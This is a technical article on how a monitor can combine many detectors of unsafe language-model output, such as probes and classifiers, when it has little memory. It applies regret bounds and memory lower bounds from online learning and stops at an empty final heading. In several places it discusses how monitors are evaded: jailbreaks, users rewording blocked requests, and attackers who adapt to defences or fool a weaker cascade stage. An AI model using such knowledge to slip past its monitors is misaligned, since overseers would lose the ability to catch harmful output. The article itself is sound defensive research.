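# Combining many detectors of unsafe AI output when the monitor can store little

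## The monitoring problem and how success is measured

Companies that deploy large language models often run a monitor alongside the model, which is software that examines each output and determines whether the user sees it. The monitor relies on detectors, which are rules or models that mark an output as safe or unsafe. A detector can be a keyword list or a second language model instructed to judge the first. It can also be a probe, which takes less computation than a second language model. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the hidden states (internal vectors of numbers) that the deployed model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind put into production. They studied prompts and left outputs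 for future work, but a probe on outputs has the same form.

A monitor can quickly accumulate many detectors. The guardrail in *Safe responses matter* (2026) has one classifier for each layer of the model. It keeps the layers that score above 0.9 on validation data and releases a text if more than half of the classifiers classify it as safe. According to *Bandits for Online Calibration*, Meta combines handcrafted and learned risk models into a single score used to rank content for human review.

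Testing detectors in advance only partly shows an operator which ones to trust. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, OLMo-2-7B was the preferred model when at most 5% of the content was harmful, while Qwen2.5-32B was preferred under most other conditions. The benchmark has only about 200 items per test set, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. It seems much safer to conclude that the ranking depends on how common harmful content is, since this follows from simple arithmetic on misses and false alarms. Operators rarely know how common it will be before deployment, which is a good reason to let the monitor learn from experience which detector to follow.

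The standard learning method, multiplicative weights, keeps a running score for every detector. Since 2022, starting with *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues), theorists have studied what a learner can achieve if it stores far less than one number per detector. This work belongs to a field called prediction with expert advice. In monitoring terms, an "expert" is a detector and a "day" is a round in which one output is scored and then labelled. The theorems concern abstract experts, and no published experiment appears to have run the low-memory algorithms on real safety detectors, so claims about monitoring that rest on these theorems appear to be untested.

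### One round

The order of events within a round matters, because it determines what the monitor has to go on when it acts. Adapted to monitoring, the protocol that Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, set out goes like this:

1. The deployed model produces an output.
2. The detectors score it. A probe gives a number, and its verdict is "unsafe" if the number exceeds a threshold.
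3. The monitor picks one detector, using what it has stored from earlier rounds and some random numbers, and acts on that detector's verdict. It might release the output, block it, or pass it to a person.
4. A label arrives, "safe" or "unsafe", for instance from a human reviewer. The label fixes the loss of every detector in this round.
5. The monitor updates its stored state and discards everything else about the round.

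Step 4 is optimistic, since labels in a real service may come late or never. Step 3 can include a cascade, which Kramár and colleagues also tested. Their cascade uses the probe's verdict when the probe's score is very high or very low, and calls a large language model for the cases in between. A cascade with fixed thresholds still gives one verdict per output, so it can enter the protocol as one more detector.

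This framework has a precedent in content safety. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models as safety experts and proposed an online learner that selects one of them in each round and incurs its loss. With only three experts, the learner does not need to save memory.

### A running example

Suppose a model has 40 layers, and one probe is trained for each combination of a layer and one of 50 harm categories, making 2,000 probes. Each probe can run at any of 50 thresholds, and each threshold gives a different yes-or-no rule, so the monitor has n = 40 × 50 × 50 = 100,000 detectors to choose from. Suppose it receives T = 1,000,000 labelled outputs.

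This example is much larger than the published systems. Kramár and colleagues place their probes at a single layer in the middle of the model and focus on one kind of harm, and the risk taxonomy of Ghosh and colleagues has 13 critical and 9 sparse categories. The example also has more structure than the theory requires. One probe score determines the verdicts at all 50 thresholds, whereas the theorems treat the 100,000 detectors as unrelated. Peng and Rubinstein mention that structure among the experts might allow better trade-offs, but leave this for future work.

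### Loss

A detector's loss in one round measures how bad it is to follow that detector, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. An operator who thinks a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm can set the loss to 1 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm, and the theorems apply without change. The theorems require only that the loss have an upper limit. If that limit is ρ instead of 1, the bounds of Srinivas and colleagues grow in proportion to ρ.

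Published papers differ on which error to weight more heavily. *Safety-Flag* includes a setting that penalizes a miss ten times as much as a false alarm, while Kramár and colleagues, who were concerned about flagging ordinary programmers' requests, put the heaviest weight on false alarms. The operator chooses the weights, and that choice can change which detector ranks best.

### Regret

Regret compares the monitor with the best single detector in hindsight:

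R = Σₜ ℓₜ(iₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

Here iₜ is the detector the monitor followed in round t, and ℓₜ(i) is the loss of detector i in that round. The first sum is the monitor's total loss, and the second is the total loss of the detector that did best over all T rounds. Because the monitor picks detectors at random, the theorems bound R either on average over its random choices or with high probability.

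Average regret is δ = R/T. Srinivas and colleagues use "regret" for the average, while Peng and Rubinstein use it for the total. In the running example, an average regret of 0.01 is a total regret of 10,000.

The table shows three detectors over six rounds, with a loss of 1 for any wrong verdict.

| Round | Label | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Monitor followed | Monitor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
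| 1 | safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 1 |
| 2 | unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 5 | unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 6 | safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 3 | | 3 |

The best single detector is A, with M = 2 mistakes (M always stands for the mistakes of the best detector). The monitor made 3 mistakes, so its regret is R = 3 − 2 = 1, and δ = 1/6, or about 0.17. Regret can also be negative, because the benchmark is one detector for the whole period and a monitor that switches detectors at the right moments can beat it. If the monitor had followed B in round 2, C in round 5 and A in the other rounds, it would have made no mistakes, for a regret of −2.

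A has the lowest total when both errors count equally, because it marks every output as safe and most outputs are safe. The running example contains many detectors like A, since any probe flags nothing if its threshold is high enough. If a false alarm counts as 0.1 and a miss still counts as 1, the totals become 2.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.3 for C. The best detector is then C, which caught both harmful outputs but raised three false alarms. The monitor's own total is 1.2, so its regret is 0.9. If an operator weights both errors equally, the monitor may learn to flag nothing, which is correct under that weighting.

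A monitor with low regret can also perform badly if all the detectors are bad. Suppose again that all mistakes count equally, and that six more rounds follow, each with a harmful output in a new style that gets past A, B and C. The monitor and every detector miss all six, so the monitor now has 9 mistakes in 12 rounds and the best detector has 8. Regret is still 1, and average regret has fallen from 1/6 to 1/12. Such joint failure is plausible, since Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

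The running example has a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose 1% of the million outputs are harmful, spread evenly over the 50 categories, and each probe fires only on its own category. A probe that is perfect on its category catches 200 harmful outputs and misses the other 9,800, so M = 9,800. A monitor that marks everything as safe makes 10,000 mistakes. Its total regret is only 200 and its average regret is 0.0002, even though it catches no harmful outputs. The operator can avoid this by running a separate learning problem for each category, with its own labels and 2,000 detectors, or by adding detectors that combine several categories. Either way, the operator has to choose the detectors before the algorithm, because no regret bound can make up for a poor set of detectors.

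### What the monitor can look up and what it can keep

Most of the theoretical results rely on full feedback, meaning that after each round the monitor can learn the loss of every detector, including the ones it did not follow. For safety detectors this is fairly natural once a label exists, because running a probe does not alter the output, and comparing the probe's verdict with the label gives its loss. Srinivas and colleagues note that when the answers are yes or no, their algorithms need only the correct answer, because the losses follow from it.

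Each query still takes computation, because it requires running one detector on one output to learn the detector's loss. Full feedback allows up to n queries per round. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of queries as well as the memory. Probes need less computation than the number of queries suggests, since 2,000 scores determine all 100,000 verdicts. If the detectors were separate language models, full feedback would be infeasible at this scale.

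Memory, written S, is the number of machine words that the monitor carries from one round to the next. It does not include working space within a round. Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited space while it processes a round's losses. Their algorithms don't need that space, because they can go through the losses once, one detector at a time, without holding the whole list. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) similarly lets the algorithm look up single entries, because a stored copy of the list would use memory proportional to n.

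Srinivas and colleagues apply a stricter measure of space to their own algorithms, which suits monitoring. They count the space needed to store detectors' verdicts until the label arrives.

A word is long enough to hold a number of about the size of n × T. In the running example, this product is 10¹¹, which takes 37 bits, so an ordinary 64-bit word is enough. S does not include the memory needed to store the detectors, such as the weights of 2,000 probes. The theory takes the detectors as given and reduces the memory used to record how each one has performed.

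### The order in which outputs arrive

A monitor with little memory can track the performance of only a few detectors at a time. Whether a detector's short-term record predicts its long-run performance depends on how the traffic arrives, and the theorems differ in what they assume about this.

With **independent identical draws**, every round comes from the same fixed distribution, regardless of earlier rounds. An operator gets this kind of traffic by labeling outputs picked at random, with replacement, from a fixed archive.

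In the **random-order** model, the set of rounds can be anything, even one chosen by an adversary, but every ordering of it is equally likely. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) defines random order the same way for streaming algorithms in general. For example, an operator might shuffle last month's outputs and replay them through the monitor. In Srinivas and colleagues' version, the shuffle moves whole rounds, so each output keeps its own verdicts and label. Random order includes independent draws as a special case.

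In an **arbitrary order**, the sequence may be the worst possible, but it does not depend on the monitor's choices. Theorists also call this an oblivious adversary. For example, somebody might post a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) on a forum, and thousands of people who don't know how the monitor works might copy it that week. The traffic would change abruptly, but not in response to the monitor. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes similar drift at Meta, where violation trends change over time and alter which risk models are most reliable.

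An **adaptive adversary** is a source of outputs that reacts to what the monitor did earlier. An everyday example is a user who rewords a blocked request until something gets through. Peng and Rubinstein define the adversary as knowing which detector the monitor followed in every past round, which is more than such a user would normally find out. Peng and Zhang also consider a stronger adversary, who knows how likely the monitor is to choose each detector next.

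Regret becomes a doubtful measure once the source reacts to the monitor. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example that can be adapted to monitoring. Suppose that attackers watch the first round. If the monitor follows detector Y, they find a trick that beats every detector from then on; if it follows any other detector, they give up. A monitor that starts with Y loses 1 in each later round, but its regret is zero because every detector it could have switched to loses as much. Had it started with another detector, it would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret misses this because it holds the attackers' behaviour fixed while it swaps the detector. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the monitor with what would have happened, including the attackers' reactions, if it had followed one detector throughout.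 *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) takes the same view and calls ordinary regret inadequate for adaptive adversaries.

Regret keeps its plain meaning for the other three kinds of traffic. An algorithm that works on traffic in arbitrary order also works on traffic in random order, and one that works in random order also works on independent draws. If no algorithm can succeed with a given amount of memory on independent draws, none can succeed with that amount on any harder kind of traffic.

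## The method that stores every detector's record, and when its memory matters

The multiplicative weights method gives every detector a numerical weight and lowers it whenever the detector makes a mistake. The monitor follows each detector with probability proportional to its weight, so it gradually shifts toward the detectors with the best records. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) traces the idea to game theory in the early 1950s and describes how researchers in several fields rediscovered it.

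### The update rule

The method works like this:

1. Before the first round, the monitor sets the weight wᵢ of every detector i to 1.
2. In each round, it follows detector i with probability pᵢ = wᵢ / W, where W is the sum of all the weights.
3. When the label arrives, it works out the loss ℓᵢ of every detector, including those it did not follow.
4. It replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢ × (1 − ηℓᵢ).

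The learning rate η (eta) sets how much the monitor lowers a detector's weight after a mistake. A common variant, called Hedge, multiplies the weight by exp(−ηℓᵢ) instead, which is almost the same when η is small.

The table shows the method applied to detectors A, B and C from the earlier six-round example, with η = 1/2, so each mistake halves a detector's weight. The expected loss in a round is the total probability of the detectors that were wrong.

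| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Wrong detectors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | C | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | A | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | B, C | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | B | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | A, B | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | C | 0.40 |
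| Total | | | | 3.03 |

The weights end at 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A has twice the weight of each of the others because it made one mistake fewer. The method's expected number of mistakes is 3.03 and the best detector made 2, so the expected regret is 1.03. A monitor that picked a detector uniformly at random each round would have made only 2.67 mistakes on average. Six rounds are too few for past performance to be a useful guide, and the method only helps over longer periods.

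### Why the monitor picks at random

Follow-the-leader uses whichever detector has the lowest total loss so far. It does well when rounds are independent draws and one detector has a lower average loss than the rest, but it can also fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two detectors. After the first round, where their losses are ½ and 0, the first detector's losses alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and the second's alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round on, the leader is always the detector that is wrong in that round. Over T rounds, the monitor is wrong almost every time while each detector is wrong only about half the time, so the monitor's regret is about T/2.

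A weighted vote does not fully solve this. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem*, recall an example with two detectors that always disagree. Any monitor that doesn't use randomness can then be wrong in every round, even though one of the detectors is right at least half the time. A monitor that picks at random avoids this because nobody can know its choice in advance.

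### The regret bound

Arora, Hazan and Kale prove their bound by watching the total weight W. In each round, W shrinks by a factor of 1 minus η times the monitor's expected loss in that round. If L is the monitor's expected loss over all rounds, W ends at no more than n × exp(−ηL). W also cannot be smaller than the weight of the best detector, which is (1 − η)^M after M mistakes. Putting the two together gives, for η up to 1/2:

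L ≤ (1 + η)M + (ln n)/η

In the three-detector run, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 2 + 2 × ln 3, or about 5.2, so the actual value of 3.03 is well below the bound.

For Hedge, de Rooij and colleagues derive a bound that does not involve M:

R ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if the monitor learns too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to individual rounds. The sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln n / T), which gives R ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

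In the running example, with n = 100,000 and T = 1,000,000, the best η is about 0.0096 and the bound is about 2,400. The monitor should therefore expect to make at most about 2,400 more mistakes than the best detector over the million outputs, an average regret of 0.0024 per output. Each mistake lowers a detector's weight by only about 1%. A detector with 100 more mistakes than another still has about 38% of the other's weight, but one with 1,000 more has only about 1/15,000 of it.

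This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. An operator who doesn't know T can lower the learning rate over time instead. Chernov (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln n) for that case, or about 3,400 here, in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*.

The 2,400 reflects how badly multiplicative weights can actually perform, not just a loose proof. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, construct sequences on which its regret is √(T ln n / 2) in the limit of many rounds. In these sequences, two groups of detectors alternate in being right, until one detector pulls steadily ahead near the end. Real traffic is unlikely to look like this, so I expect the actual regret to be lower, but no theorem guarantees it.

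The bound holds for any traffic, even traffic chosen by an adaptive adversary who knows all the current probabilities, although regret is a questionable measure of success against such an adversary.

A monitor that catches nothing can still meet a regret bound of 2,400. In the earlier example with 1% harmful outputs, such a monitor had a regret of only 200. Splitting the problem by category, one of the remedies suggested there, helps much more than a better algorithm would. Each category then has 2,000 detectors, and if one of them is perfect, M = 0. With η = 1/2, the first bound above limits the monitor to about 15 expected mistakes in that category, which has 200 harmful outputs. The 50 categories together still need 100,000 weights.

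### The size of the record

At 4 bytes each, 100,000 weights take up 400 kB, less than many photo files. Memory is therefore usually not a constraint for one monitor, and the operator should use the full method.

It's safer to store each detector's total loss than its weight. With η = 0.0096, the weight of a detector with 11,000 mistakes is too small for a 4-byte floating-point number and becomes zero. The total can't exceed a million, so it fits in a 4-byte integer when every loss is 0 or 1. The monitor can then compute the probabilities from differences between totals. Other established methods need about as much memory. For example, Srinivas and colleagues describe follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and follows the detector with the lowest result, but it still stores a total for every detector.

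### Holding and running the detectors

The record is also small compared with the detectors themselves, whose memory S does not include. If each of the 2,000 probes in the running example is linear, with one parameter for each of the 8,000 numbers in a hidden state, the probes have 16 million parameters in total. At 4 bytes each, these take 64 MB, or 160 times as much as the record. Detectors that are separate language models are larger still. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measures the memory of combined defences by their total number of parameters, and the components it includes range from 86 million to 20 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the smallest takes 172 MB and the largest 40 GB.

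Multiplicative weights needs every detector's loss in every labelled round, so shrinking the record would not by itself reduce the computation needed to run the detectors. Some newer methods run only two detectors per round, which matters a lot if the detectors are language models.

Probes avoid most of this computation because they reuse hidden states, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) treats as available without extra computation. Estimates of the saving vary with what the probe is compared to. Kramár and colleagues report a cost more than 10,000 times lower than that of language-model classifiers, while *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports roughly a million times less computation than a separate language-model monitor. At either figure, an operator can run thousands of probes.

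A 2025 study from Anthropic shows how such detectors perform. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to get information about building bioweapons. They tested them on disguised versions of dangerous questions and on prompts that people had written to attack other classifiers, along with harmless prompts. They compared three kinds of detector:

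- linear probes on the model's hidden states
- copies of the largest model in which they retrained only the final layer or layers for classification, sharing the earlier computation with the original
- separate classifiers, built from models of five sizes

They scored each detector by how much harmful content it caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The table gives their costs as a percentage of the cost of running the largest model. They withheld the true costs for commercial reasons, so the figures for the two probes that average over tokens and for the retrained layer are only illustrative.

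| Detector | Cost (%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over all tokens | 0.1 | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1 | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

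The two probes that need the least compute differ only in how they combine scores across tokens, but the one that uses a moving average is much better than the one that averages over the whole text. A short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changes the overall average but stands out in a moving average. Retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve results. Choices like these are one reason there are so many candidates, since every layer and every way of combining scores gives another probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points also vary a lot in quality.

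The study has two limitations that matter for monitoring outputs. The detectors saw only prompts, and nobody attacked them directly, so their performance against an attacker who targets a probe is unknown. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that goes further on both counts. It uses a probe to screen whole exchanges, including the model's outputs, and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. This used about 40 times less compute than running the original classifier on everything, and in a trial on production traffic the system flagged 0.05% of it. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all the test questions.

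### One record for each customer

Memory starts to matter when a company needs many records. Suppose it has a million customers and wants to learn which detector works best for each one, perhaps because a hospital and a games studio produce very different traffic. The customers can share one copy of the detectors, but each needs its own 400 kB record, for a total of 400 GB.

That is expensive to keep in fast memory but much less so on disk, which would work because the monitor only needs a customer's record when that customer sends an output or a label comes back. It's also unclear how much the company would gain from storing all this. A customer with 1,000 labelled outputs has a regret bound of about 76 mistakes, or 7.6% of the outputs, and for a customer with 100 the bound is 24%. Sorting the customers into 1,000 groups would reduce the records to 400 MB and give each group far more labels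 to learn from. The case for a low-memory method is strongest when customers differ too much to be grouped and each has plenty of labels.

### Pairs of detectors as candidates

An operator might also want many more candidates than detectors. Regret compares the monitor with the best single candidate, so the comparison includes a combination of two detectors that works better than either alone only if that combination is itself a candidate.

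Detectors B and C from the six-round example show how combining detectors can help. Each makes three mistakes on its own. A rule that flags an output as unsafe only when both B and C flag it makes only two mistakes, in rounds 3 and 5. Detector A also makes two mistakes, but it never flags anything, whereas the combined rule catches the harmful output in round 2.

There is evidence that real detectors can complement each other in this way. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two-stage systems in which a detector that uses little compute discards prompts that look harmless and the largest classifier classifies the rest. These systems sometimes did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. They think this is because the two make different mistakes, so the weaker one removes many false alarms and few real attacks. They warn that the weaker stage may be easier for an attacker to fool,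 and an attack discarded there never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier caught more together than either did alone. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by passing 8% of cases from a probe to a language model, though their error bars are wide.

With 100,000 detectors there are about 5 billion pairs. At 8 bytes each, their records take 40 GB, as much as the 20-billion-parameter detector mentioned above. Adding a second rule for each pair, "unsafe if either detector says so", would double this. Tracking pairs raises the regret bound only from 2,400 to about 3,340, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. So tracking pairs improves the guarantee if the best pair makes at least 940 fewer mistakes than the best single detector, or about one fewer per thousand outputs. I think that is plausible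 given the results above, but nobody appears to have measured it on a large collection of detectors.

Computation may be a bigger obstacle than memory here. Updating 5 billion records in each of a million rounds takes 5 × 10¹⁵ updates.

Most of these pairs are also nearly redundant. The 2,000 probes form only about 2 million pairs, and trying 50 thresholds for each probe raises the count to 5 billion. Fixing one threshold per probe would cut the record to 16 MB. Keeping all the thresholds but pairing only detectors for the same category would take about 800 MB. An operator should try these options before accepting the extra regret that comes with a low-memory algorithm. They eventually stop being enough, though, as storing all combinations of three detectors would take about 1.3 million GB.

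### Detectors spread over several servers

Sometimes the monitor has enough memory for every record, but collecting the losses takes a lot of communication. For example, a company might run its model in several data centres, each of which measures how the detectors perform on its own traffic, while a central coordinator chooses which detector to follow everywhere. To report every loss to the coordinator, each of s servers would have to send n numbers in every round.

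Woodruff and Zhou study this as the distributed experts problem. Their coordinator stores a total for each of the n detectors and runs multiplicative weights as usual, so the method reduces communication but not memory. The servers send nothing in most rounds, and the coordinator scales up the losses it does receive to compensate. In the remaining rounds, each server multiplies its losses by random factors and sends only the results above a threshold. The coordinator can estimate a detector's combined loss across all the servers from the largest of these results.

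If the loss is the sum over servers, total communication is about (n + s)/δ² for a target average regret of δ per server, ignoring logarithmic factors in both quantities. An earlier protocol from 2025 needed about n/δ² + sT, which keeps growing with the number of rounds. In the running example with δ = 0.01, the basic version of the new protocol uses about 1% of rounds.

Their experiment is small and does not involve safety. They treated machine-learning models as experts and datasets as servers. Their protocol used less communication than the earlier one and chose better models than ordinary multiplicative weights with full information. They attribute the better choices to a poorly tuned learning rate in the ordinary version.

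## What a small memory rules out

The monitor may not have room for the full record if an operator wants one for every customer or every pair of detectors. How much a smaller record hurts depends on whether the operator wants prediction or identification. In prediction, the monitor has to follow detectors well enough that its total loss ends up close to that of the best one. In identification, it has to name a detector whose total loss is close to the best.

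A monitor with a full record can both predict well and identify the leading detector, because it can look up which detector has the lowest total error. With little memory, it may only be able to predict well. Identification can require memory proportional to n, the number of detectors, while prediction can often use far less. Finding the leading detector is therefore not a necessary step in prediction, although Peng and Zhang note that researchers usually regarded it as one.

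### Why naming the best detector takes so much memory

Srinivas and colleagues prove this with the set disjointness problem. Two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a set of numbers between 1 and n. The sets share either one number or none, and Alice and Bob must find out which by exchanging messages. By a classical theorem, they need to exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they use randomness and accept occasional errors.

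A monitor that could identify a good detector with little memory would give them a cheaper way:

1. Alice makes up T/2 rounds in which detector i is right if i is in her set and wrong otherwise. She runs the monitor on these rounds.
2. She sends Bob the contents of the monitor's memory.
3. Bob continues the run with T/2 rounds of his own, in which detector i is right if i is in his set and wrong otherwise.
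4. The monitor names a detector. Bob checks whether its number is in his set and asks Alice whether it is in hers. If it is in both, the sets overlap. If not, they don't.

The table shows an example with six detectors, where Alice holds 1, 3 and 4 and Bob holds 2, 4 and 6.

| Detector | In Alice's set | In Bob's set | Rounds in which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 50% |
| 2 | no | yes | 50% |
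| 3 | yes | no | 50% |
| 4 | yes | yes | 100% |
| 5 | no | no | 0% |
| 6 | no | yes | 50% |

If the sets overlap, the shared detector is never wrong and every other detector is wrong at least half the time, so even a monitor guaranteed only to come within 0.49 of the best average loss must identify the shared detector. Step 4 adds only a few bits, so nearly all the bits communicated are the contents of the monitor's memory, which must therefore hold a number of bits proportional to n.

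Halfway through, any detector that has done well so far might be the one that also does well in Bob's rounds, so the monitor has to remember which detectors have done well, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of them.

This gives a short direct proof for a monitor that uses no randomness. The proof adds an extra detector that is right in 75% of the rounds in each half. If the memory has fewer than n bits, two different sets for Alice must leave it in the same state. Some detector is in one of these sets but not the other. Suppose Bob's set contains only that detector. With one of Alice's sets, it is right in every round and the monitor should name it. With the other, it is right in only half the rounds and the monitor should name the extra detector. The monitor gives the same answer in both cases, so it is off by 0.25 in one of them.

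Predicting well with the same six detectors is easier than identifying the best one. A monitor can follow detector 1 in the first half, then switch to detector 2 when detector 1 starts to fail. It makes few mistakes without identifying detector 4 as the one that was right throughout.

The argument requires all of Alice's rounds to come before Bob's, so it applies only when traffic can arrive in any order. If the rounds came in random order, a detector that is right half the time would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right 30 times in a row. The monitor could then test detectors a few at a time and discard the poor ones quickly.

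### Why counting successes does not help

Computer scientists have good low-memory algorithms for finding heavy hitters, the items that appear most often in a long stream. A monitor could try to use one by appending a detector's ID to a stream each time that detector is right, then looking for the most frequent ID.

Suppose there are five detectors and ten rounds. One detector is right every time, and the other four are right six times each. A stream that names a detector each time it is right has 34 entries, and the best detector accounts for 10 of them, or 29%. A standard algorithm with k counters is sure to find any item that makes up more than 1/(k + 1) of the stream, so three counters are enough.

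Srinivas and colleagues describe how, when n is large, the other detectors' combined successes far outnumber those of the best detector. If one of 100,000 detectors is right in all of a million rounds and each of the others is right in just over half, the best detector's successes make up only 0.002% of the stream, even though it is right almost twice as often as any other. The same algorithm would then need about 50,000 counters.

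Counting mistakes instead of successes doesn't solve the problem. The best detector is then the one whose number never appears among the mistakes, and the set-disjointness argument rules out any low-memory method that always finds it.

### Naming a detector for the future

Operators usually care more about which detector will do well next month than about which did well last month. Brukhim, Cesa-Bianchi and Ciliberto (2026) study this prediction problem in *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits*. Their learner tries one option per round and sees its reward, then commits to one option for a future window whose start and length it chooses. It succeeds if that option's average reward over the window is within ε of the best option's. A monitor would test detectors for a while and then commit to one.

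Past results help even though the rewards may come in arbitrary order. The method picks a random block of rounds, with a length between roughly √T and T. It samples options at random during the first half of the block, then uses only the option that earned the most in that half for the rest of the block. This works because rewards stay between 0 and 1, so an option's average reward can't change sharply between the two halves of a block at every length. At a randomly chosen length, the two averages are usually similar.

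The guarantee is too weak to use for monitoring. The error can never exceed 1, but the bound on it is 20/√(log T), which is about 4.5 for a million rounds and drops below 1 only after about 2⁴⁰⁰ rounds. The theorem also limits the number of options to about the fourth root of T, or 32 in the running example. Brukhim and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an error below 1/(8 log T). That limit is far below the current bound, so a better guarantee may be possible.

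The memory bound is more relevant in practice. If the window covers a fixed fraction of all the rounds and the learner chooses in advance when the window starts, it needs a number of bits proportional to n to achieve an error of about 0.1, even if it sees every option's reward in every round.

The proof again uses set disjointness, but the learner might choose a window that falls entirely within Alice's rounds or entirely within Bob's. So the switch from Alice to Bob comes at a random time, which gives the window a fixed chance of having at least two-fifths of its length on each side. Over such a window, an option in both sets averages a reward of 1, an extra option that earns rewards only around the switch averages 0.8, and every other option averages at most 0.6. A correct answer therefore reveals whether the sets overlap.

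The memory needed can fall a lot if a few options earn nearly all the rewards. To measure how concentrated the rewards are, Brukhim and colleagues square each option's total reward in a window, add up the squares, and divide by the square of the best option's total. If this ratio is at most φ in every window of at least √T rounds, memory of order φ is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. For example, if two options almost always earn a reward and the rest almost never do, φ is small however many options there are.

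Collections of detectors are unlikely to meet this condition. If one of 100,000 detectors is always right and the others are right half the time, the ratio is about 25,000. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, any detector that flags very little is right about 99% of the time, so the ratio can be close to 100,000. An operator could get a small ratio by rewarding detectors only for catching a new attack that nearly all of them miss. But then a detector that flags everything would get the top score, so the operator would have to account for false alarms separately.

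### The minimum memory for following detectors well

Prediction takes less memory than identification, but there is still a minimum. Srinivas and colleagues prove that a monitor that reliably achieves an average regret of δ needs memory of at least the order of

S ≥ n / (δ²T)

They prove this for independent draws, so it also applies to random order, arbitrary order and adaptive adversaries.

The proof compares two kinds of traffic. In one, every detector is right or wrong at random with equal probability. In the other, one hidden detector is right slightly more often, with probability about ½ + 3.5δ, and the rest are unchanged. A monitor with average regret δ must be right in about ½ + 2.5δ of the rounds if the hidden detector exists, and will be right in about half of them if it doesn't. We can therefore tell from the monitor's accuracy which kind of traffic it received, so its memory must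 have carried enough information to distinguish the two.

When δ = 0.01, the hidden detector is right 53.5% of the time. The gap between 53.5% and 50% reaches two standard deviations after about 800 rounds. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/δ².

Srinivas and colleagues use a known result, a strong data-processing inequality, to show that the monitor cannot compress the results of those 800 rounds into a few bits. If the monitor's memory holds one bit of information about a detector's record, it holds at most about δ² bits about whether that detector is better than a coin. Over the whole run, the monitor must therefore write down roughly 1/δ² bits about that record.

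The hidden detector could be any of the n, so the monitor must gather about 1/δ² bits of information about each. In traffic with no hidden detector, the detectors' records are independent, so information about one doesn't help with another. The total is therefore about n/δ² bits.

The monitor doesn't have to hold all this at once. Imagine that a different person handles each round and passes the memory on to the next. There are about T handovers and each carries at most S bits, so S × T must be at least about n/δ². Dividing by T gives the bound. (It counts bits while S counts words, but the difference is only a logarithmic factor.)

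The division by T means the monitor can test detectors in turn. A million rounds allow 1,250 tests of 800 rounds each, so to cover all 100,000 detectors, the monitor must test at least 80 at a time. The formula gives 1,000 rather than 80 because it leaves out constants.

If every output were safe, a monitor could ignore the detectors, always answer "safe" and never be wrong, so its accuracy would be no evidence of how good the detectors are. To prevent this, the proof adds a random mask. A separate coin is flipped each round, and if it lands heads, the label and all the verdicts are reversed. Suppose the label is "safe" and three detectors answer "safe", "unsafe" and "safe". After the reversal, the label is "unsafe" and the answers are "unsafe", "safe" and "unsafe", so the first and third detectors are still right. However, the monitor can no longer predict the label without a good detector,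 and if all the detectors guess at random, no strategy is right more than half the time on average.

### How regret changes with memory

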